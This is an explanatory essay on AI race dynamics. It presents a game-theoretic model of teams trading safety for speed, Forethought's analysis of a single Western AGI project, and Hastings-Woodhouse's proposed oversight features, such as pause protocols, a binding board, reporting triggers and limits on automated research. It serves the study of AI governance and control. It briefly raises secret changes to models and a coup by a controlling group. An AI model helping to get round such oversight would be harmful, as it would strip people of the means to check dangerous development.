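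Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know neither their own capability nor each other's. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.98, its chance of winning rises by 0.02/2, or one percentage point, which adds at most 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 2% chance of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01. The team therefore gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

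If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead in capability without risking defeat. Suppose their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2. The rival would do so because it gains nothing from losing, while winning would give it almost a 20% chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the average risk of disaster is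 42%.

The same formulas give these risks for other cases with μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a strong and therefore careful team is more likely to win. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

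The table supports merging the American laboratories, since fewer teams would be racing. But a merger might reduce the risk only slightly if it also increased enmity between the remaining teams. Suppose it reduced five teams to one American and one Chinese project, and the new national rivalry raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. If every team knew the others' capabilities, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42%.

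In this model, better spying can make the race more dangerous, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts its safety. However, a leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions, which happens in a quarter of cases with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2. Ignorance here is different from a false alarm, since the teams never believe that a rival is closer than the evidence suggests.

The percentages depend on invented inputs, and the model assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it creates by cutting safety. Real officials may not know this, especially if someone has altered the assessment before it reaches them.

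### Would one Western project slow the race?

Forethought, a research group, examines the same choice without a formal model. Combining the West's computers would probably speed up American development, but it could also reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead has more time to pause when its systems become dangerous. A single project would also end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete.

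Several things could cancel out the longer lead. China might centralize its own work, perhaps faster than the United States could. It might also try harder to steal the American model or to slow the project by other means, such as blockading Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. An American monopoly could also become slow and bureaucratic. And if the government had created the project to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a long lead.

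The most serious concern is that nobody will be willing to use the project's lead to slow down for safety work, since a longer lead makes the project safer only if someone does. In 1988 American officials hurried to restart the Savannah River reactors even though they could have waited. A single project with a rule about when to use its lead would be much safer than one that only promised to win.

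Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have fewer rivals able to detect a secret change to its models, and a small group that controlled it might be able to stage a coup. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and thinks the design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central body could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models close to the best. Alternatively, separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models.

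Regulated companies look like a better choice than a government-run project if the government can enforce a common pause, since they preserve outside expertise. The American government has not yet written a rule for such a pause, so for now each company must decide whether to stop while others continue.

### Seven safety features and an official in a hurry

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Her seven features are proposals for making such a project safer if it happens, based on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many people she interviewed or where they disagreed, and nobody has tested the features together.

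Suppose the head of the project receives an intelligence report that China is about to overtake it, and wants to start the next training run tonight. The table shows the obstacles to doing so.

| Feature | What it adds | Would it bind the official? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports of dangerous capabilities, and a channel for dissent | Only if a statute required it |
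| Pause protocols | Stops that staff can trigger, and approval before each new stage | Briefly; afterwards it depends on the board |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with power over training and internal use | Yes, if Congress gave them that power |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A specialized inspector and a separate team to estimate the danger | The inspector partly; the team no |
| Geopolitics division | Independent intelligence on rivals, and plans for crises | No |
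| Verification project | Technology for checking that countries obey an AI treaty | No |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI may speed up its own development | Only with the board's authority behind it |

Most of the protection depends on the board, which would have to approve specified research uses of a finished model and any training above each new threshold of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing its members much as the president and Senate choose those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but unlike that board, it could refuse permission. More dangerous decisions would need a supermajority. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes, so two members could block a run.

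The law would also have to specify what happens when board seats are empty. The nuclear plants keep running while their board lacks a quorum, but an AGI project should be unable to start a new run without one, which would give the president a reason to fill the seats. He could still appoint people who agree with him. The project head could also argue that the run is a strategic decision and that the board may rule only on technical ones, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the boundary between the two is not sharp.

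A board whose decisions are binding is also open to the objection that unelected experts could stop a project an elected president considers vital. Congress could address this by letting only the president overrule the board, through a signed order that states the estimated risk and goes to cleared legislators before the run starts. The president could then accept a danger openly, while the project head would still be unable to waive the review.

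The pause protocols would take effect before anyone could invoke urgency. Any technical employee worried about an imminent and extreme danger could have a designated colleague halt training. The employee would have to justify the pause within an hour or so, and if the threat was credible, the board would be told within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line. A saboteur could misuse the protocol, but only briefly. A project head might replace the designated colleague with someone slower to act, so the board should make that appointment.

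The developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough, before training a model, before further training that shapes its behaviour, before using it inside the project, and before giving it new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing case for much more capable models, so she expects the project to pause often. An official who regards every delay as dangerous would therefore object to the project's basic design, not just to one of its rules.

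Reporting needs fixed triggers because leaders under pressure may prefer not to ask for reports. The project would report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective computing power grew by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's factor was two and Anthropic's was four, so 64-fold growth would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule and three under Anthropic's. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Officials could hardly claim to be too busy for such a fast warning, but they could still restrict who receives it.

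Technical staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel of experts outside their chain of command, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A representative could speak for them so they stayed anonymous. The panel would help with a doubtful safety case, but probably not with a run due to start within hours, unless the rules also suspended the run while the panel met.

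A special inspector general would have statutory access to the project's records. In the Defense Department, the secretary can already stop some sensitive audits on national security grounds, but Congress then receives notice. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every stage. If the law did not also protect this team, the project head could cut its staff or start a training run before it had finished its estimate.

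The geopolitics division would check whether the project is as urgent as claimed. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants to keep intelligence on China away from the people building AGI, who might use it to justify moving faster. One institution she takes as a model is the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military trends. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that office to close in March 2025, which shows how easily a secretary can remove an independent source of unwelcome findings.

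The limits on automated research would be the most tempting to drop, because AI that improves AI could produce the lead the official wants. If such AI made development 30 times faster, reviewers might have to do 30 times as much work in the same period. A team of ten would then need to grow to 300 or spend a thirtieth of the time on each change. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the acceleration, which the board would have to approve along with the rest of the research plan.

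The verification project could work at a national laboratory, outside the secret core, on tools such as chips that cannot be used for forbidden training runs. An official could cut its budget without delaying the AGI project. The United States would then have no good way to check whether China had also paused, and a later official who wanted to keep going could cite that as a reason.
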